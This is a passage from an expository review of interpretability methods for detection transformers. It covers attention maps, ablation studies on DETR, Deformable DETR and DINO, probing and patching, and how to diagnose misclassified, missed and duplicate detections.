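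Paul and colleagues also removed the positional encodings from the cross-attention keys, because these tied class queries to particular places in the grid and caused artefacts in the maps. A detector would probably perform worse without these encodings, since it has to place a box.

The evidence for INTR consists mostly of examples. When Paul and colleagues edited out the red spots on a Red-winged Blackbird, INTR no longer classified the bird correctly. When they recoloured a Baltimore Oriole's belly to resemble an Orchard Oriole's, INTR classified it as an Orchard Oriole. In both cases the attention changed sharply at the edited part. These edits are a better test than grey patches because the edited images still look like birds, but there are only a few of them, and people chose which features to edit.

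They also report deletion and insertion scores on a standard set of bird photographs:

| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| INTR's attention | 0.786 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| RISE, a masking method for classifiers | 0.56 | 0.30 |

These numbers don't measure how faithful the maps are to INTR. To compare all three methods fairly, Paul and colleagues used one classifier, a ResNet-50, to score the altered images, so INTR's maps show which parts of a bird matter to a different network. Grad-CAM and RISE were explaining the ResNet itself and still did worse, which suggests that INTR's attention finds features that are useful for recognising birds in general. To test whether INTR's own answers depend on those features, we would have to give the altered images to INTR.

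INTR's interpretability came with lower accuracy on some datasets. It reached 71.8% on those bird photographs, against 83.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50, though it was 9 points better on fish and within 5 points on the other six datasets. Replacing the encoder with a much larger one raised the bird accuracy to 83.2%. *Prompt-CAM* (2025) describes a successor that drops the decoder and works with many pretrained image transformers. Training it only involves learning the class-specific inputs and the shared vector. Its maps are cleaner and sharper than INTR's, but that doesn't necessarily make them more faithful.

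## What happens when parts of the detector are disabled?

Most of the tests so far changed the image rather than the detector. To find out whether DETR needs a particular component, we can disable that component, run the detector on ordinary images and measure what gets worse. Researchers call this an ablation.

An attention map can't show what would happen if part of the detector were disabled, however well the map lines up with the object. If the encoder has already put enough information into every cell on a cat to identify it, the map could cover the cat precisely even if the label hardly depended on where the query attended. For this reason, Kadem and Zheng class attention maps as after-the-fact explanations and argue that only an intervention can establish which components drive a prediction.

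In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain which claims about language models an intervention can support. In their terms, seeing that attention usually falls on the reported object is evidence of an association. Disabling the attention and watching accuracy fall is evidence of an effect, but only an average one, for the inputs tested and the chosen way of disabling it. Knowing what would have happened to one particular detection takes stronger evidence. An ablation can therefore show that DETR generally needs cross-attention to place boxes, but not which cells the left-hand cat's box depended on.

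### Random damage to three detectors

In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) damaged trained DETR, Deformable DETR and DINO models and scored them on COCO's validation images without retraining. They separately damaged the object queries, the encoder's self-attention, the decoder's self-attention and the decoder's cross-attention.

In the attention layers, the ablation tests zeroed randomly chosen runs of 32 weights in $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. One DETR attention layer has 6,144 such runs. In the object queries, the tests zeroed individual numbers. Each test zeroed 5, 15, 30 or 50% of a part in all layers at once, and was repeated with 100 random draws so that the result wouldn't depend on a single selection.

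As a rough estimate for a DETR map, zeroing half of $W_Q$ halves the query vector on average, and zeroing half of $W_K$ does the same to the keys, so their dot product falls to about a quarter. A cell that scored 4 above another used to get $e^4\approx 55$ times as much weight, and now gets about $e^1\approx 2.7$ times as much. With 30% of each matrix zeroed, the ratio is about 7. The damage therefore tends to flatten the attention, as well as adding random errors and weakening the value vectors.

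Hütten and colleagues scored boxes and classes separately. Their measure of box quality was generalised IoU, which lowers the ordinary IoU when two boxes leave much of their joint surroundings uncovered:

$$\mathrm{gIoU}(A,B)=\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)-\frac{|C\setminus(A\cup B)|}{|C|}$$

Here $C$ is the smallest box that encloses both $A$ and $B$. For classification, they paired predictions with annotated objects by generalised IoU, discarded unpaired predictions, and computed F1 on the pairs. On a scale up to 100, the intact DETR scored 70.4 for box quality and 85.2 for F1.

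### DETR needs its encoder most

These are the results for DETR with half of each part zeroed:

| Damaged part | Change in box quality | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | −39 points | −29 points |
| Decoder cross-attention | −26 points | Stable until this level |
| Object queries | −9 points at most | About −5 points at most |
| Decoder self-attention | Almost none | Slight gain |

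Hütten and colleagues had expected the decoder's attention to matter most and the encoder's least, partly because DETR lost only 3.9 AP when Carion and colleagues trained it without an encoder. But a network trained without an encoder can learn to compensate for its absence, while a decoder trained with an intact encoder can't adapt if the encoder is damaged after training.

The cross-attention row is the most relevant to the maps. Box quality fell steadily as the damage increased, while classification held up until the highest level. DETR evidently needs precise cross-attention more for placing a box than for naming the object. This makes sense if the encoder has spread enough information across the cat's cells that a query can recognise the cat from almost any of them, whereas finding its left edge takes information from particular places. The result also agrees with the ODAM examples,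 in which DETR's box maps highlighted the extremities but its class maps looked more like the encoder's attention.

The figures of 39 for the encoder and 26 for cross-attention don't measure each part's share of the work. The encoder comes first, so damaging it also corrupts everything that cross-attention collects. The same percentage of zeros may also damage one part much more than another. The results do show that the decoder can't make up for a badly damaged encoder, which is a good reason not to treat the decoder's map as a complete explanation of a detection.

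Hütten and colleagues also damaged one layer at a time, at the 30% level. In the encoder, this reduced box quality increasingly from the fourth layer onwards, but F1 showed no clear trend. In the decoder, damaging the cross-attention of later layers generally reduced box quality more, up to the fifth layer, but damaging the sixth had less effect than damaging the fifth. A map of only the last layer, a common choice, therefore omits the layer whose cross-attention most affected box quality in this test. Classification improved slightly, by up to 1.3 points, whichever decoder layer they damaged.

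A layer may contribute to detection even if damaging it has little effect. If two layers collect the same information about the cat's edge, the detector may perform much worse only when both are damaged.

### Deformable DETR is harder to damage

Damaging the encoder's self-attention hurt Deformable DETR only about half as much as it hurt DETR. Damaging Deformable DETR's cross-attention lowered box quality much as it did in DETR, but didn't affect classification even at 50% damage. When layers were damaged one at a time, only the last encoder layer made a notable difference (3.6 points of box quality), and no single cross-attention layer mattered much.

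Hütten and colleagues attribute Deformable DETR's extra robustness to deformable attention, which concentrates on a few useful points. Some of that robustness may have a simpler explanation, a difference in the test. Deformable attention has no keys, and it predicts its sampling positions and weights with separate layers, which they list as a target for future experiments. They therefore seem to have damaged only the value matrix. In DETR they disturbed both where a query attends and what it collects, but in Deformable DETR they disturbed mainly what it collects.

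The object queries were more fragile. Zeroing 5% of their values lowered performance by about 6 points, although the drop from zeroing 50% was similar to DETR's. Zeroing only the values that set the initial reference points had almost no effect, so the model barely needs those learned starting positions, even though the first layer places its sampling points around them.

### DINO's unused content queries

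In DINO, each query starts with a box from the encoder and a learned content vector. Hütten and colleagues noticed that 58% of the numbers in these content vectors were within 0.05 of zero, compared with about 4% in the object queries of the other two detectors. They then set all of them to zero, and the detector got no worse.

This might have been a quirk of one trained model, so they trained DINO again, once in the normal way and once with the content vectors fixed at zero throughout:

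| Version of DINO | Box quality | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model, intact | 81.27 | 84.88 |
| Existing model, content set to zero | 81.30 | 86.03 |
| Retrained normally | 81.63 | 85.45 |
| Retrained normally, content then set to zero | 81.61 | 87.64 |
| Retrained with content fixed at zero | 81.08 | 86.90 |

The retrained model didn't need its content vectors either. The version trained without them scored about half a point lower on box quality. Hütten and colleagues think the vectors help early in training and then go unused. The difference is small enough that it could be chance variation between training runs, but the main result held in both models.

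When the query content is set to zero, the 900 queries entering the decoder differ only in their boxes, which come from the encoder. This is another reason to look in the encoder, rather than at the decoder's sampling points, to explain how DINO first located an object.

DINO was also the most robust of the three in other ways. Damaging the encoder's self-attention caused only minor losses, and damaging any single attention layer had almost no effect. Hütten and colleagues attribute this to a training rule called "look forward twice", in which the loss on one layer's box also trains the layer before it. That is plausible, but they didn't test a DINO trained without the rule, and DINO differs from Deformable DETR in several other ways.

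### Discarded predictions

The scoring does not penalise duplicate boxes, and this weakness matters for some of these conclusions. Suppose a damaged detector puts two confident boxes on the left-hand cat, with IoUs of 0.90 and 0.88. The pairing step matches the first box to the cat and discards the second, so the detector gets full credit for the class and a high score for the box. Under AP, the second box would count as a false detection.

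The intact models suggest that this problem occurs in practice. DINO is a much stronger detector than DETR by AP, but its F1 here is slightly lower (84.9 against 85.2). The classification score must therefore leave out much of what makes a detector good.

The result for decoder self-attention is the least safe to rely on, because one of self-attention's main functions is to prevent duplicate detections. Hütten and colleagues suggest that DETR could save parameters by sending the object queries directly to cross-attention, but I would want to see the average precision (AP) before accepting this.

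Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders*, ran a more targeted test of the same component. They picked one object in each image and found the query with the best prediction for it, called the leader, and the query with the second-best. They then stopped the second-best query from attending to the leader in one decoder layer by setting the attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. As a control, they blocked attention between the leader and a query that wasn't on the object. They did this on 710 images each for DETR and DINO.

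They measured a prediction's quality as its class probability times its IoU with the object. Relative to the control, cutting the link raised the second-best query's quality by 0.096 in DETR and 0.037 in DINO. But when each object kept its original query, the average quality over all the objects in the image fell by 0.006 in DETR and 0.009 in DINO. After they matched queries to objects again, the loss in DETR was no longer distinguishable from zero, but most of the loss in DINO remained.

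The second-best query's gain is what we would expect if attending to the best query normally keeps it from reporting the same object, although Zhang and Zhang don't claim to have identified the mechanism. The gain may also explain why Hütten and colleagues saw so little effect, because their pairing step tends to discard these improved second-best predictions.

The size of such an effect depends on how we disable the link. Deleting a link makes the softmax redistribute its weight among the remaining queries. When Zhang and Zhang instead swapped the leader's weight with that of an unrelated query, the results differed. In a further test on 128 COCO images per model, the deletion failed the sensitivity check they had set in advance, so the effect may not be general.

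### Readable information and used information

Researchers often study what information a vector contains by training a small network, called a probe, to predict something from it. Kim and colleagues trained probes to estimate distances from the final decoder vectors of DETR and related detectors. A good estimate shows that the vectors contain the information, but the detector may never use it.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared the two in an image transformer that they had trained to count black shapes on a blank background. The model has a vector for each patch of the image and one summary vector, from which it reads the answer. They probed these vectors for the count at each of its 12 layers. They also tested whether the model used them, by a method called activation patching:

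1. Run the model on an image with two objects, A and B, and store its vectors.
2. Run it on the same image without B, for which it normally answers "one".
3. During this second run, replace one vector with the stored vector from the same place and layer.
4. See whether the answer changes to "two".

Replacing A's vector in a middle layer did change the answer to "two". This is surprising because A is present in both images, and the new vector comes from the same object in the same place. By that layer, the vector must have contained some information about the rest of the image, which the model used. But probes at that depth read the count from such vectors with poor accuracy.

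In the last layers, by contrast, probes read the count from the object vectors with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those vectors no longer changed the answer. Probes could also read the count from the summary vector from the middle layers onwards, but replacing it changed the answer only near the end.

Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of simple synthetic images on one model, so their result shows that what a probe can read from a patch and what the model uses can differ, but not how often they do. The order of the layers wouldn't carry over to DETR. Their model answers from the summary vector, so the patch vectors necessarily stop mattering at the end, whereas DETR's decoder reads the cells leaving the encoder. But the warning still applies to detectors. If a probe can read "cat" from a cell on the couch, we still don't know whether the cat query used that cell, and a bright spot there on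 the attention map wouldn't settle the question.

### Removing cells from a detector

Unlike blocking a detector's attention to a region, zeroing its weights affects every query, cell and image, so it can't show whether the cat query needed the cells on the cat's head.

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate 3D Object Detection Models via Zero-Shot Attention Key Pruning*, came closer while trying to make detectors faster. They worked with eight detectors that predict 3D boxes from several cameras, most of which have thousands of cells and full cross-attention. After an early decoder layer, their method gives each cell $j$ an importance score:

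$$S_j=\sum_{i\in\text{top }k} c_i\,A_{ij}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is query $i$'s attention to cell $j$, averaged over heads, and $c_i$ is the query's highest class score. The sum covers only the $k$ queries with the largest $c_i$. The method then deletes the lowest-scoring cells, so no query can attend to them in later layers, and the detector continues without retraining.

One of the detectors, StreamPETR, has 4,224 cells in its smaller version. Xu and colleagues removed 2,000 of them in two steps, and mean AP fell from 38.0 to 37.9, compared with 26.9 when they removed 2,000 at random. In a larger version, they removed 21,000 of 24,000 cells, and mean AP fell by only 0.3 points.

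This is good evidence that when a dense attention map shows no confident query attending much to a cell, the detector can usually do without that cell from then on. The class scores were important, because ranking cells by attention alone, summed over all queries, gave clearly worse results when many cells were removed at once. Most queries don't end up reporting an object, so their attention is a poor guide to which cells the detections depend on.

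The experiment is weaker evidence that any particular bright cell is necessary. Random removal hurts performance because it removes some cells that matter, but Xu and colleagues didn't target the brightest cells. The first decoder layer still attended to every cell, so the queries may have kept information from cells removed in later layers. Each deletion applied to all queries at once, so the results can't explain an individual detection. The method doesn't work with deformable attention, which has no full attention map to rank.

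No published experiment seems to have blocked or swapped one query's attention to chosen cells in a detection transformer and recorded what happened to that query's box and class. For the left-hand cat, it could go as follows:

1. In every decoder layer, set the cat query's attention scores for the cells on the cat's head to minus infinity, and leave all other queries alone.
2. Record how far the "cat" probability falls and how far each side of the box moves.
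3. Repeat this with other cells that had the same total attention, some elsewhere on the cat and some in the background.
4. As a check on the method, keep the original attention weights and replace the head cells' value vectors with those from a photograph without a cat.

If blocking the cells on the head did more harm than blocking cells elsewhere with equal attention weights, that would show that the weights alone understate the head's importance. If neither made much difference, the query may have received the same information from other cells, or from another query through self-attention, so a thorough test would have to block that route too. Even a clear result would apply only to the cells on the head, not to its pixels.

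## What can the maps reveal about wrong, missed and duplicate detections?

People who debug a detector mostly want to explain its mistakes, but most of the tests so far used correct detections. Attention maps help more with some kinds of mistake than others. They are easiest to use when the detector has found an object but given it the wrong class, because we then know which query to plot.

### Wrong classes

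Xiang and colleagues looked for predictions that located an object well but misclassified it, using a pretrained DETR on COCO. For each annotated object, they took the prediction whose box overlapped it most. If the IoU was above 0.9 but the class was wrong, they counted a classification error and plotted the query's cross-attention from the last decoder layer, without fusing several layers as EIVE does.

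In some of Xiang and colleagues' examples, DETR labelled a person "bed" when the attention spread to pillows, a quilt or wooden boards. For correctly labelled people, the attention stayed mainly on the body. DETR labelled a chair "couch" when the attention covered the cushion as well as the wooden armrest, and a cup "bowl" when the attention missed the handle. Xiang and colleagues conclude that these errors often occur when the model attends too much to context or to parts that don't distinguish the class.

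That hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is a few pictures, which don't show how often the attention spreads to the bedding when the label is right. If it spreads this way for most people in beds, and DETR labels nearly all of them correctly, the spread explains little about the errors.

The label could also have influenced the attention. The last layer's attention depends on a query vector that five earlier layers have changed. If "bed" already scored higher than "person" after the fourth layer, the sixth layer may attend to the pillows because of the label. DETR's output modules work after every layer, so it would be easy to check when "bed" first scored higher.

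The selection rule may also include cases that aren't classification errors. A person lying in bed can have almost the same box as the visible part of the bed, so the "bed" prediction might be a correct detection of the bed. The rule as described also has no minimum confidence, so it could pick a query that DETR would never report.

The missing test is to remove the pillow and see whether the label changes. Suppose the query gives "bed" a probability of 0.60 and "person" 0.30, and we replace the pillow in the photograph with a plain sheet. If the probabilities change to 0.25 and 0.65, the pillow was part of the evidence for "bed". If both fall to 0.10, the edit has probably just made the scene harder to recognise. We would also need to make edits of the same size elsewhere in the image to check that the pillow matters more than other regions. Paul and colleagues' edited bird images show that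 such tests are practical, at least on a few images.

### Missed objects

If DETR misses a bicycle, there are 100 queries but no confident "bicycle" prediction to explain. We have to choose a query ourselves, and different rules can lead to different maps. Here is an invented example with two candidates:

| Query | Probability of "bicycle" | IoU with the bicycle | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.017 |
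| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 |

Our explanation for the missed bicycle can depend on how we choose the query. Choosing the best box gives us query A, while EIVE's rule, which multiplies the two numbers, gives us query B. A's map might cover the bicycle neatly, suggesting that DETR attended to the right place but didn't recognise the object. B's map might fall mostly on the rider, suggesting that DETR confused the bicycle with the rider.

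A's low probability is also hard to interpret. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, found that detection transformers tend to give one query per object a realistic confidence and push the others close to zero, even when their boxes fit well. They derive this from the training loss. If a query has a probability $P$ of being the one matched to an object, the loss is lowest when the query gives all the real classes together a probability of

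$$\frac{P}{P+0.1\,(1-P)}$$

where 0.1 is the reduced weight on "no object" in DETR's loss. For $P$ of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, this gives about 0.91, 0.53 and 0.09. A low score can therefore mean that the object is ambiguous, or that training has suppressed this query in favour of another. Park and colleagues point out that we can't tell which when the detector is in use. The well-placed query A may be a suppressed duplicate of a query that also failed to report the bicycle.

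Checking all 100 queries avoids some of this arbitrariness. If none of them gives the bicycle much attention in any layer, the problem probably started before or during cross-attention. If several do, we should look at what happened to the information afterwards. Either result helps narrow down where the problem occurred, but doesn't explain why the model missed the bicycle.

### Rebuilding the image from inside DETR

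We can also look for the stage at which the bicycle disappears, without choosing a query. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) trained separate networks to reconstruct the inputs of DETR's backbone, encoder, decoder and output modules from their outputs. To rebuild an image from the 100 final decoder vectors, they reconstructed the encoder's output, then the backbone's output, then the pixels.

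In examples from Rathjens and colleagues, a bicycle and some potted plants that DETR had missed began to fade in the images rebuilt from the backbone and encoder, and were absent from those rebuilt from the decoder. By contrast, where DETR had wrongly reported a second fire hydrant or stop sign, the later reconstructions looked more like the reported object. The researchers report that a check of 200 randomly sampled errors supports these trends.

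Colours also drifted towards those typical of the class. A stop sign that the team had coloured green stayed green in the image rebuilt from the backbone but turned red in the one rebuilt from the decoder, and a grey giraffe turned yellow.

Some of this must come from the rebuilding networks. DETR's final output contains only boxes and class probabilities, so any colour in an image rebuilt from it must come from what those networks learned about typical pictures. When Rathjens and colleagues kept only the boxes and the top class for each object, a dark shape resembling a person appeared beside a horse, although no such shape was visible at earlier stages. In another test, they replaced a random 20% of the cells' vectors with noise, and the standard rebuilding networks filled the gaps with plausible content.

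The drift isn't purely an artefact, though. The same approach preserved the altered colours when applied to ViT, an image-classification transformer. Recolouring whole images lowered ViT's accuracy but did not affect DETR's. DETR evidently doesn't depend much on exact colours, whether or not its decoder vectors still contain them.

The missed bicycle's absence from a rebuilt image is weak evidence that the information is gone. The rebuilding networks learned to minimise average error, which favours blurred, typical content over faint details. When Rathjens and colleagues ran DETR on the rebuilt images, it scored only about 5 AP on those from the backbone or encoder and 3 on those from the decoder, so many objects that DETR had detected in the original photographs must have become unrecognisable too.

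The object's disappearance after the decoder also tells us little beyond the fact that DETR missed it, because the output modules predict "no object" from the same decoder output vectors. Fading before the decoder is more informative. If the fading reflects a real loss of information, the problem began before cross-attention, so no query's map could show where it started.

### Duplicate detections

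Several queries can attend to the same object while only one reports it. Non-maximum suppression, the older rule for removing duplicates, goes through the predictions from most to least confident. It deletes any box that overlaps too much with an already kept box of the same class, so it can delete a correct detection when two cats sit close together.

Carion and colleagues found that non-maximum suppression improves DETR's predictions less in deeper decoder layers, and they attribute the change to self-attention between the queries.

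Hu, Sun and colleagues, in *DAC-DETR*, tested the role of self-attention more directly by removing it from the decoder of a trained Deformable DETR. They followed four queries with boxes on the same bear:

| Query | Score without self-attention | Score with self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

With cross-attention alone, the four queries gathered around the bear and had similar scores. Self-attention raised one score and lowered the other three. The best box also moved closer to the group's original centre, while most of the others moved away.

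This is only one image, but a training experiment is consistent with this explanation. Hu and colleagues trained Deformable DETR with an extra decoder that had no self-attention and could match several queries to each object. After 12 epochs, this raised AP from 43.7 to 47.1. When they added self-attention to the extra decoder, AP was 43.1. Learning to gather queries seems easier when self-attention isn't dispersing them at the same time.

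There is better evidence that the duplicates' scores fall than that their boxes move. Park and colleagues examined predictions on thousands of COCO images and found that those suppressed often still had accurate boxes.

Self-attention can choose between duplicates only if they differ in some way. *MDS-DETR* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) points out that two identical queries would produce identical predictions, because the decoder treats its queries as an unordered set. In this detector, the last layer ranks the queries by confidence and lets each one attend only to those ranked above it. A duplicate can then attend to the stronger query on the same object and have its score lowered. Queries that have no stronger duplicate attend to an added vector instead. This last layer has no cross-attention, so it chooses between duplicates without producing a cross-attention map.

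In an ordinary detector, queries 1 and 2 on the bear could have almost the same cross-attention map, and query 2's map would not explain why its score fell from 0.42 to 0.14. We would have to look at the self-attention between the queries, or block it as Zhang and Zhang did.

### Following a query across layers and scales

Shi and Ma (2026), in *Reading Decoder Trajectories*, judge whether a detection is reliable without using its attention weights. Their method, CQTR (Counterfactual Query-Trajectory Reliability), follows a query's box and class through the decoder. It works on detectors that are already trained and doesn't change their weights. CQTR runs the detector at its normal input size and again at a larger one, where small objects cover more cells. For each prediction from the larger image, it calculates

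$$a=\Big(\prod_{l=L-2}^{L}\mathrm{IoU}(b^{(l-1)},b^{(l)})\Big)^{1/3},\qquad c=\Big(\prod_{l=L-3}^{L}\frac{p_y^{(l)}}{\max_k p_k^{(l)}}\Big)^{1/4},\qquad e=\sqrt{ac}$$

Here $L$ is the number of decoder layers, $b^{(l)}$ is the query's box after layer $l$, and $p_y^{(l)}$ is that layer's score for the query's final predicted class $y$. The value of $a$ is high if the box hardly moves over the last three steps, and $c$ is high if the final class was at or near the top in the last four layers.

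For example, successive IoUs of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98 give $a\approx 0.94$. If the final class scored half as much as the top class in the first of the four layers and was the top class in the other three, then $c\approx 0.84$ and $e\approx 0.89$. CQTR then raises or lowers the prediction's confidence by at most about 5%, depending on how $e$ compares with the image's median.

A second correction reduces scores when detections from the two image sizes conflict. Suppose the larger image produces a "bed" that has an IoU of 0.9 with a "person" from the normal image, and the "person" has a confidence of 0.81. The conflict is then $0.9\times\sqrt{0.81}=0.81$. CQTR multiplies this by 0.1 and so lowers the "bed" score by about 8%. For each combination of detector and dataset, CQTR uses only one of the two corrections, selected using statistics from 100 unlabelled images.

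To check whether $e$ predicts correctness, Shi and Ma sorted small-object predictions from 100 images per dataset into five equal groups. They counted a prediction as correct if it had an IoU of at least 0.5 with a small annotated object of the same class:

| Dataset | Correct in the lowest group | Correct in the highest group |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 1.4% | 17.6% |
| TinyPerson (distant people) | 0.5% | 19.0% |
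| VisDrone (drone images) | 4.8% | 30.8% |

Stable predictions were much more likely to be correct, but most of them were still wrong, partly because the test included predictions with a confidence as low as 0.05. Shi and Ma don't report how well the final confidence alone would have sorted the same predictions. A query can also be consistently wrong and still have a high $e$, for example if DETR labels a person "bed" in all of the last four layers and the box stays still.

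CQTR improved AP for all nine detectors on all three datasets, by 0.75 to 1.65 points on COCO. The results for RT-DETR show where the gains came from:

| Version | COCO AP | TinyPerson AP | VisDrone AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.09 | 9.19 | 15.11 |
| Larger image only | 54.18 | 12.99 | 17.13 |
| Full CQTR | 54.21 | 13.04 | 17.23 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from enlarging the image. Following the queries through the layers added 0.03 points on COCO, and the conflict correction added 0.05 and 0.10 on the other two datasets. The reliability measure may therefore be more useful for flagging doubtful detections than for improving the detector.

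Enlarging the image can also help diagnose missed objects. On COCO, this change alone raised RT-DETR's AP on small objects from 34.7 to 38.5 with the same weights. If the detector misses a bicycle but finds it when we enlarge the photograph, it can recognise the bicycle, and the original input size probably contributed to the miss.
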